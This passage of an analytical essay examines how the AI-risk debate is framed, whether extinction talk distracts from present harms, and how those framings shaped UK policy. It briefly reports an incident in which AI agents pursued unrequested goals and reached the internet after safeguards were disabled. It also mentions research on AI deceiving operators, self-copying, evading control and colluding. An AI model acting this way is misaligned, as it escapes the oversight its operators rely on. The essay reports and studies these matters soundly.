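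The worry had spread by November, when Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources for the claim that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Some want training to stop, and others fear that executives will choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

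Critics had already replied. The science writer Philip Ball attacked the coverage of Coxon in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026). Ten days later the socialist magazine Jacobin published Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). In November the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick gave an interview published as *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026).

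Here is one way to code four of these contributions:

| | Coxon's posts | Amodei's essay | Ball's September article | Mollick's interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI that could kill everyone | AI abilities outrunning safeguards | Fraud, deepfakes and other present harms; a gullible public debate | Effects on jobs and schools that get too little discussion |
| Cause | A race between companies | AI that speeds up AI research; commercial pressure | Careless companies; media that don't question insiders | Talk of extinction crowding out other subjects |
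| Moral judgement | Companies are gambling with other people's lives | Building too fast is reckless, but not building denies people cures | Blaming "rogue" AI lets companies off | People can choose how AI is used, and should |
| Remedy | Researchers should demand different conditions | Outside evaluators, then coordinated limits | Urgent laws against present harms | Policies that favour helping workers over replacing them |
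| Who or what acts | Companies and their staff | AI agents, companies, governments | Companies, engineers, journalists | Chief executives, policymakers |
| When harm comes | By the end of the decade | Within 6–12 months, then growing | Now | Now and soon |
| Evidence | What AI's builders believe; recent progress | The summer's incidents; the pace of research | Security failures at OpenAI; outside experts | Conversations with chief executives |
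| Framings | Existential (main), goal conflict, social justice | Goal conflict (main), existential | Social justice (main), loosely | None of the three (main); some social justice |

A second coder could reasonably dispute several of these entries. Ball's is the hardest to classify. His concern with who answers for harm belongs with social justice, but he writes more about credulous journalists than about inequality. Amodei's entry may surprise readers who know the essay from the news. Le Grand Continent's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026) introduced it to French readers as a response to existential risks. But one of his two reasons for slowing down is that OpenAI's agents pursued something nobody had asked for, and the damage he quantifies is hundreds of billions of dollars. His other reason, that AI progress could outrun people's ability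 to understand and control the systems, would fit either the existential or the goal-conflict framing.

Coding the same author at two dates can also show what changed. Le Grand Continent recalls that in January Amodei already described AI as an existential risk, but thought slowing down was impossible because authoritarian states would carry on. By September he saw the same problem but proposed a different remedy. His view of how fast AI was moving and what it might soon do had changed. Anyone who had assigned him to a camp in January would have predicted the September essay badly.

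### Where they talk past each other

Ball and Amodei discuss the same incident and hardly disagree about the facts. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who explains that OpenAI's engineers had turned off safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The engineers could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. Amodei accepts that the incident did little damage. He worries about a more capable group of agents that is just as badly aligned.

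Ball explains why something went wrong in the summer, and Amodei predicts what could go wrong next year. Neither answers the other, because neither discusses whether good security and an attentive engineer would still be enough against a much stronger model. Ball's explanation is a reason to demand better security now, but it doesn't show that better security will always work.

The framings also differ in the subjects of their sentences. Amodei describes agents "sacrificing themselves for the success of the group". Ball complains that this makes the agents sound like a natural phenomenon, such as a virus. He also quotes the linguist Brigitte Nerlich on a report about the incident that OpenAI commissioned. The report used words like "coordinators" and "recruiters" for the agents but never described the corporation as the investigator responsible for them. This is a good observation, but it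 applies only partly to Amodei, who also tells every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

The argument over Hubinger's 10% is similar. Hubinger offered the number as a personal estimate, and Ball says it seems "plucked out of thin air". That is a fair criticism of journalists who repeated it without asking where it came from. But an estimate with no method behind it could be too low as easily as too high, so Ball's criticism is a reason to ignore the figure but not evidence that the danger is small.

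In October, Ball went further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the real answer to the warnings concerns their framing and has little to do with probabilities. He thinks the industry has persuaded people that only its own experts can judge the danger. He is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on whether governments could stop it. But if the chance of extinction were 10%, describing it differently wouldn't change that. An objection to a framing can show that the public has heard from too few kinds of expert, but it can't settle how likely extinction is.

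Mollick doesn't contradict Coxon. He says people should "obviously" worry about an apocalypse, but complains that the subject leaves no room for a thousand other things. Both men could be right about the risks they describe. They would disagree only if attention to one risk reduces attention to the other, which researchers can measure.

Coxon and Marcetic differ on the facts about AI's abilities, though they are discussing different tasks. According to a caption in the Jacobin article, exaggerated claims about those abilities are to blame for AI's use in war and health care. Coxon warned readers not to underestimate the technology. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, so it is hard to argue that AI's abilities in general are overstated. But a hospital can still buy a system that isn't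 reliable enough for its patients. To compare the two views directly, an editor would have to ask Coxon and Marcetic about the same system doing the same job.

### How researchers have divided the debate

The answers a coder gets depend on the categories. Academic studies have used several sets, and these don't line up.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare one manifesto from each of three groups. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents people who fear extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents accelerationists, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars. Oldenburg and Papyshev ask what future each text describes, who wins and loses, how AI fits into the history of technology, and whether people can still change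 the outcome.

MIRI argues that everybody loses if superintelligence is misaligned, and it calls for an international halt or strict limits. Andreessen presents builders as heroes and regulators as obstacles. DAIR wants technology to be accountable to marginalised communities, and it defends the right to refuse a harmful system even if engineers could build it.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three narratives treat AI's course as predetermined, which narrows the choices that governments consider. Their own evidence doesn't support this well. They report that DAIR regards AI as something people can reshape or reject, and MIRI would be unlikely to call for a halt if it thought one was impossible. The study also uses only one text per group, and its methodology mentions no second coder. Groups state their positions most strongly in manifestos, so the three texts probably exaggerate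 how far apart ordinary members are. Oldenburg and Papyshev call the analysis a snapshot that doesn't cover every position.

A much larger study began without the groups. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used a computer model to find recurring topics in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They then asked AI professionals what they made of the topics, in 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, before and after the surge of public interest in AI. They found three debates:

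- Method: do developers design AI from the top down, or do its abilities emerge from enormous amounts of computing power?
- Mind: is an AI system an ordinary tool or something more like a humanlike "digital mind"?
- Morality: should people slow AI's development or speed it up?

Positions in these debates don't follow the usual camps. On morality, MIRI, which calls for a halt, and DAIR, which defends refusal, both oppose Andreessen. Ball and Amodei are far apart on mind, since Amodei writes about devoted agents and Ball about engineers who weren't watching. Yet both want governments to do more, and that may matter more to a politician who needs votes for a law than whether they agree on what an AI system is.

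The interviews were with AI professionals, so they show less about how patients or job applicants understand these systems. The texts date from 2018 to 2024, before the autumn dispute.

Anthis and colleagues also describe a scheme by Gilardi and colleagues with four narratives: existential risk, accelerationism, immediate societal risks and balanced risks. Mollick would fit easily into the last category, but Oldenburg and Papyshev's scheme has no obvious place for him. Readers therefore need to know a scheme's other categories to interpret a count of articles "about existential risk".

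In *Discourse analysis of academic debate of ethics for AGI* (2022), Ross Graham made a narrower comparison, between academic work on the ethics of artificial general intelligence by technical authors, such as computer scientists and physicists, and work by authors in philosophy and neighbouring fields. Both groups thought the subject was fundamentally about reducing existential risk, but they disagreed about who should be in charge. The technical authors leaned towards government by experts, and the philosophical authors towards democratic control. Graham would have missed this difference if he had coded only the problem.

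### Mistakes that coding can catch

The word "existential" is a poor guide to which framing a text uses. The summary of Garrison Lovely's Jacobin article *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) refers to "existential risks, from extreme labor market disruption to security dangers". Those risks include job losses, which are not extinction, and the proposed remedy is to take on the industry's concentrated power. A search for "existential" would nonetheless group the article with Hubinger. The words "safety" and "harm" cause the same problem. The outlet is no better a guide, because Jacobin published this article and Marcetic's within three weeks of each other.

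Headlines can also mislead. The headline of Mollick's interview includes the phrase "doomsday hype", but in the published answers he never calls the warnings hype. A coder who read only the headline would record him as a sceptic about extinction risk.

Treating two camps as the whole field is harder to avoid, because journalists like a fight between two sides. The autumn dispute supports Bristow and colleagues' objection to such stereotypes. Coxon fears extinction and also objects to private companies making the decision alone. The Associated Press reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The summary of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* sets aside whether AI will cause extinction, warns of catastrophic harm anyway, and asks why "ruthless private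 companies" have so much power. Coders who must choose one camp for each text will miss these combinations of concerns.

A text's framing can't reveal its writer's motive, since a sincere person and a salesman could write the same sentence. According to the summary of Richard Seymour's Jacobin article *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), insiders who warn of extinction really mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Some executives may well think so, but the framing of their warnings doesn't show it.

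Evidence about motives has to come from elsewhere. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still has a financial interest through his stake in OpenAI, but a person trying to raise Anthropic's value would not normally give up his share of it first. Ball, one of the harshest critics of the warnings, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith, though that doesn't make them right. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, so his claim that pressure to race would lead to cut corners is a forecast.

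Omissions are the easiest thing to miss, because readers fill them in without noticing. The blanks from step 2 help reveal them. Hubinger's reply, as Nolan and Stanciuc quote it, gives a probability and a date but no remedy and no account of how the extinction would happen. People who took the danger seriously drew quite different conclusions. Coxon quit, Sanders promised a ban, Amodei proposed to go more slowly, and Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, which he believes "is trying its best".

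For each blank, a coder can write down the premise that would connect the problem to a remedy. For example, someone who argues for a pause from a 10% chance of extinction has to believe that a pause would lower the chance, that other countries would join or matter little, and that the delay would do less harm than it prevents. Hubinger asserted none of these premises, so an official who cites his number in support of a pause has added all three and should be ready to defend them.

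## Checking whether the framings crowd each other out

Mollick's complaint that talk of extinction leaves no room for other subjects is an example of the distraction claim, the idea that attention to extinction draws concern, people or money away from harms AI already causes. If the claim is true, putting extinction at the top of a list leaves less attention or fewer resources for those harms, however likely extinction is. Otherwise, an official can take extinction seriously without taking anything away from patients or job applicants.

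Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues argue in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that talk of distant AI disasters draws attention away from present harms. According to the university's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, they believe technology leaders and the journalists who quote them dominate the debate, so the public hears less about algorithmic discrimination, AI-generated child sexual abuse, exploited workers in poorer countries and misinformation. Jecker points out that most people in the industry need not fear that a biased algorithm will deny them a loan or parole, and that its leaders have a financial stake in AI.

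Others have made similar complaints. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. In *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender object that too much AI research comes from corporate labs or industry-funded academics, when policy should be based on sound science.

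Jecker and her colleagues cite a figure that authors in the technology industry produced 71% more publications on AI ethics than academics did between 2014 and 2022. That is a good reason to worry about conflicts of interest, but it doesn't show that those authors wrote about extinction, or that anyone wrote less about discrimination because of them.

### Four predictions

The distraction claim combines at least four predictions, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

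| What extinction talk is supposed to reduce | What the claim predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People who read about extinction worry less about bias or jobs than similar people who don't | A randomised experiment that finds no fall and is precise enough to detect a small one |
| News coverage | Editors run fewer stories about present harms than they otherwise would | Coverage of present harms that holds up during a surge of extinction stories, compared with outlets that had no surge |
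| Researchers' effort | Researchers leave work on present harms, or newcomers pass it over, in favour of extinction | Career records that show no such movement |
| Money or law | Funders and legislators do less about present harms than they otherwise would | Budgets and laws on present harms that keep pace as concern about extinction grows |

Every row involves a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, so showing that two things rose or fell together isn't enough. Swoboda and colleagues apply this to the argument that extinction talk creates hype, which attracts investment, which distracts from present harms. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk brought in money, critics would have to show that the money led someone to neglect present harms. Companies have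 a reason to pay attention to present harms, because such harms can damage their brands.

Crowding out also requires that the attention one framing gains be taken from another. Someone who starts reading about extinction may read less about football and just as much about biased hiring software.

### What five headlines did to readers' concerns

The best evidence is about public concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select a favorable result afterwards. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

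Each participant saw five headlines about existential threats, five about immediate harms, five about AI's benefits, or none. Each headline came with a short lead text. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated some or all of three things: whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

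The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. An adjusted P value close to zero means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would look significant even if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
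|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
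| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted readers from immediate harms, the seven rows about those harms should show decreases. Only one does, in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

The third experiment was larger and found a slight rise instead. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. A plain average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. A small effect on perceived impact is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

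Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely and AI as more capable of causing them, but rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, makes the fair point that this shows people consider extinction less likely, which isn't quite the same as caring less about it.

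The main limitation is that participants read five headlines once and answered straight away. Months of alarming coverage might have a bigger effect, or people might get used to it. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a reader with limited time has to choose what to read. The experiments took place more than two years before Coxon's resignation, when far fewer people had heard an insider say that AI might kill them. Hoes is more careful than the article's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says only that talk about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

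None of this tests the predictions about institutions. An editor or a foundation could neglect present harms even if readers cared about them as much as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the wider dispute as open. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

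### Counting news stories

The prediction about news coverage is hard to test because the share of stories about present harms can fall while their number rises. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI in August, 10 of them about extinction and 40 about present harms. In September a researcher resigns with a warning, and the paper runs 200 stories, 80 about extinction and 50 about present harms. A critic can truthfully say that the share of stories about present harms fell from 40% to 25%, and a defender that their number rose by a quarter.

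Neither figure shows whether extinction coverage displaced stories about present harms, because nobody knows how many of those stories the paper would have run if the researcher had stayed. If it would have run 70, extinction coverage displaced 20 of them, but if it would have run 40, the resignation brought in ten more. This number could be estimated by comparing newspapers that covered the resignation heavily with similar ones that barely mentioned it. Until someone does this, complaints like Mollick's are plausible, but the effect they describe is unmeasured.

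### Messages that make people act

Even if warnings about extinction take nothing away from other causes, they may be a poor way for campaigners to get people to act.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

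A simple way to score a message is to subtract its "least compelling" picks from its "most compelling" picks. A message shown 100 times and picked as most compelling 40 times and least compelling 15 times scores +25. People have to choose between messages, so they can't rate them all highly.

Messages about jobs came first on average. Messages about children also did very well, and more consistently. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

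With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen message can change a theme's result. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down that theme's average. The existential messages may have had a similar problem. Their poor results in nearly every group don't rule this out, because every group read the same messages.

People may also not do what they say they will. In focus groups, participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the winning theme may produce fewer petitions than you would expect from its score.

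The test can't detect whether one framing distracts people from another. Every "most" pick comes with a "least" pick, so the scores always add up to zero, and one theme can rise only if another falls. This would happen even if people's concern about AI had no limit. To find out whether a campaign about extinction makes people less willing to act on jobs, researchers would need a comparison group that never saw the campaign.

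Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to press for protection against catastrophic risks too, so they have no obvious motive to play down extinction risk. They suggest starting with harms people recognise and then building rules, such as independent audits, that would also help against larger dangers. They acknowledge that such a campaign could stall at much smaller measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

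Longer exposure can change what people think about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an evening at Harvard in March 2026 with a 13-minute talk by MIRI president Nate Soares, a moderated conversation of about 35 minutes, and audience questions. Soares wrote the analysis with the moderator, Greg Kestin. They were able to match 89 people's answers from before and after the event.

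The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate and six lowered it. Newcomers changed most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimate. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

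The respondents had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they don't represent the public. There was no comparison group, and some respondents may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask about present harms, so the survey can't show whether concern about those fell. The share who agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but the statement places it "alongside other societal-scale risks", so respondents could agree without ranking any other risk lower. One extra question about bias or jobs, asked before and after the talk, would have made the survey much more useful for testing the distraction claim.

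### What the newest polls asked

Polls after Coxon's resignation found widespread fear of extinction, though their wording varies a lot. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* report how many people are concerned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll about the level of risk. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an earlier YouGov poll for Yahoo News about how likely people think extinction is.

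| Source | Date of poll | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmarterArticles | October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| SmarterArticles | October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will advance beyond human control | 63% |
| The Express Tribune | September 2026 | A moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
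| YouGov | 2026 | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

Reading the rise from 53% to 73% as a trend would be a mistake. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance will call it unlikely but may still be very concerned. Editors who report such polls should therefore quote the verb as well as the number. Headlines often drop the verb. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans believed that AI could destroy humanity, but people can believe that without being terrified.

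Other worries had not disappeared by then. In Quinnipiac's poll, Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it, and that they fear for jobs. But we can't tell from a single poll whether these worries would have been stronger without a month of news about extinction.

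YouGov's figures suggest a better test. Since 2023, the share of liberals concerned about the end of humanity has risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives has hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. If concern about extinction displaces other worries, liberals' concern about bias or jobs should have fallen over the same period, or at least grown more slowly than conservatives'. A pollster that asked both groups about both kinds of harm throughout that period could check this. The comparison would still be weaker than an experiment, because liberals and conservatives differ in many other ways.

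### Researchers who rarely work together

Testing the prediction about researchers' effort requires evidence of what researchers do. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 216 keywords, then used a language model to remove the many irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics.

Two people then checked 120 of the model's decisions. Roytburg and Miller report that the checkers agreed on 111 of them, which is 92.5%. They also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, so that figure seems to be raw agreement with no correction for chance. If chance would have produced 50% agreement, kappa would be 0.85, which is still high.

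Next they classified authors by the keywords in their papers and looked at who wrote with whom. In 83.1% of collaborations, both authors came from the same community, compared with the roughly 50% expected if people chose co-authors without regard to community.

The separation between the fields is also less complete than it sounds. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. The share of same-community collaborations was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. These combine to exactly the overall 83.1% if every collaboration is either within one community or between the two (a mixed pair lowers both separate figures but counts only once in the total). The calculation therefore seems to have either left out the authors who work in both fields or assigned each of them to one side.

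Roytburg and Miller also measured what share of author pairs were connected by a chain of at most five collaborations. For pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, the share was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random. Pairs of ethics researchers were even less likely to be connected this closely, at 15.0%.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, looks at what researchers write about instead. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two largest AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from peer-reviewed venues, labs and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field, and from 1 to 4 on how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. They counted scores below 3 as low:

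| | Low engagement | High engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | Disengagement: 95.4% of papers | Radical confrontation: 32 papers |
| High integration | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores don't measure intent. A paper on making a robot's vision work in fog would count as disengaged simply because it has no reason to discuss discrimination. Open attacks are rare in both fields, at 1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers.

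To check the model, the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves. Their agreement with it was modest at first, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where their score differed from the model's, they read its explanation and changed their own score if they found it convincing. This raised the kappas to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures are weaker evidence because the researchers were no longer scoring independently of the model.

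The count of 59 papers could also be too low. The check included every paper the model first placed in one of the three small groups, but only 100 of the more than 3,000 disengaged ones. If the model had missed one bridging paper in every 100 disengaged ones, about 34 would be missing from the count, and a random sample of 100 would have more than a one-in-three chance of including none of them.

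Both studies are good evidence that the two communities seldom work together, but neither shows that one takes anything from the other. Cardiologists and dentists also rarely write papers together, but that doesn't mean dentistry is drawing doctors away from heart disease. If anything, researchers who stay within one field are not leaving it for the other.

To find displacement, someone would have to follow people over time and count, for example, how many researchers who studied bias in 2021 had moved to catastrophic risk by 2025. Roytburg and Miller's data could help with this because they contain authors and dates. The 51% of authors with keywords from both fields may include people who switched, people who do both kinds of work, and people whose one subject happens to match both lists. It is harder to find out what new doctoral students would have chosen if nobody had warned about extinction,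 and the answer may depend on who pays for doctoral places.

### Do worries about AI reinforce one another?

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that the distraction claim gets the psychology backwards, because people who learn a new reason to fear AI don't usually become calmer about the others. It quotes Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, as saying "I was wrong about the distraction argument". He had changed his mind more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi published, partly because he thought AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had unintentionally helped each other influence policy.

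The experiments offer only limited support for the commentary's claim that reading about extinction "clearly" increased concern about immediate risks. In the first experiment, only one rating clearly rose, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the third, all four changes were upward, but each was small enough to be due to chance.

Google searches may show the same thing. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news reports about a 16-year-old who had killed himself. Searches for "AI regulation" and "AI extinction" also rose, the latter from a very low level. A present harm may have drawn people towards the larger fear, but this was one episode, and people may search for something without becoming more worried about it.

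Reinforcement might also work in only one direction. A commenter on the same article points out that Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion covers only whether worries about extinction reduce concern about present harms, and that the reverse needs its own evidence. Someone who decides that the real problem with AI is bias may support building ever more powerful systems as long as they are unbiased. That person's concern about bias would then have increased the risk of extinction.

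The harms may also reinforce one another, as in the chain from biased software to collapse that Bohdal and colleagues describe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a similar argument about existing systems in general. But a link between harms doesn't show whether attention to one reduces attention to another.

Remedies for compatible worries can still conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models' predictions biased against marginalised groups. Similarly, releasing models that anyone can download and modify makes people less dependent on a few companies, which matters to those who fear power concentration, but it also makes misuse harder to prevent. An official who cares about both problems still has to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other.

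### Problems the two fields could share

Such conflicts are among the best candidates for joint work, because neither community can resolve them alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose five shared problems:

- **What a test can prove.** Both fields complain that popular benchmarks don't measure what their makers say they measure.
- **How safeguards interact.** A fix for one harm may cause another, and somebody has to find out who bears it.
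- **Open models.** Research on misuse needs to be combined with research on who controls AI and who can afford it.
- **Many AI systems together.** Systems that are safe separately may fail together or collude. Only six papers in the three small groups discuss this.
- **Oversight of the race between developers.** Both fields think that competition undermines safety, but ethics papers that connect the two fields rarely discuss audits or the reporting of incidents.

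Roytburg and Miller propose a benchmark that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to get around its safeguards and treats groups fairly. A hospital could use it to avoid buying software that is secure but biased, or fair until someone tampers with it. They also propose conferences where reviewers from both fields judge each paper, and research that applies one field's methods to the other's problems. For example, safety researchers' tools for examining the inside of a model could help auditors learn why it rejects certain applicants.

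So far, the overlap is mostly in values and governance. About a fifth of the disengaged papers deal with making models robust against attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers do. Shared technical work therefore has the most room to grow, but it may be the hardest to start, since researchers would have to learn each other's methods.

Joint work isn't always better, though. Many problems need specialists, and a project that has to satisfy both communities can end up avoiding whatever they disagree about. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that bridging might weaken AI governance in some cases and that confrontation can be useful. Before paying for a joint project, a funder could ask which question it would answer that a safety team and an ethics team couldn't answer separately. How safeguards interact is clearly such a question, but a conference where the two communities speak in different rooms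 wouldn't answer one.

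## Tracing a framing into laws, institutions and budgets

Governments usually have several reasons for founding an institute or passing a law, so a public warning that came shortly before may not have been the cause, though both its supporters and its critics tend to assume it was. One way to check is to trace a framing from the people who first used it to the officials who spend money or impose fines.

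1. Copy the exact words of the public statement, and note its date and authors.
2. Find an official who repeated it, and read what that official asked for next.
3. Read the mandate of any institution that followed, and find out whether it already existed under another name.
4. Read the definitions in any law, since they determine which harms count and which companies have duties.
5. Look up money and staff, keeping pledges apart from spending.
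6. Find out what the authority has enforced so far.

Each step from a framing to a law, institution or budget could have another explanation, usually an election, a scandal, a trade dispute or an older plan. A plan from April can't be a response to a statement from May, so dates can rule out a cause, but they can't prove one.

### From one sentence to a British institute

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, added that bias and misinformation were urgent too, and that societies can manage several risks at once.

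That September, European Commission president von der Leyen (2023) read the whole sentence to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. Bareis and colleagues cite the speech as evidence that the extinction narrative was already turning into policy. But only one of her three proposals follows naturally from the warning. She urged Parliament to adopt the AI Act quickly, although the Commission had already proposed that law in April 2021. She also offered AI start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers, which does not address a threat of extinction. The warning most plausibly influenced her proposal for a global panel of experts like the one on climate change, though she wanted that panel to study AI's benefits as well.

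Britain had also begun to act before the CAIS statement. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak shared the statement, wrote that the government was looking at it "very carefully", and a week later announced an international summit. Given the timing, the statement likely had some influence, but ChatGPT's release six months earlier, the March letter calling for a pause, and Britain's wish to lead the international debate may also have contributed.

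Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration covers human rights, fairness and bias before it turns to the most capable models, where it warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or problems of control. It doesn't contain the word "extinction". It ends with an agenda for future work on the most capable models, which is a better guide to its priorities than the early placement of social-justice concerns.

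The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at about the same time. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its remit runs from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists four areas for early tests:

- capabilities that could help criminals and other attackers
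- effects on society, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination
- the strength of a system's safeguards
- loss of control, including deceiving human operators and self-copying

The institute wasn't a regulator and had no power to stop a release. At this point a single public body's mandate covered all three framings.

### What the change of name removed

On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Under the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

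Kyle maintained that the institute's work wouldn't change. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on", and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. This is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed discrimination among the first things to test. Kyle may have been right about how the staff spent their time, but the mandate did change.

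The existential and goal-conflict framings stayed in the AI Security Institute's mandate, partly in the language of national security, but much of the social-justice framing did not. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain could not ignore them. The institute still lists alignment, control and AI systems' ability to evade control among its research areas.

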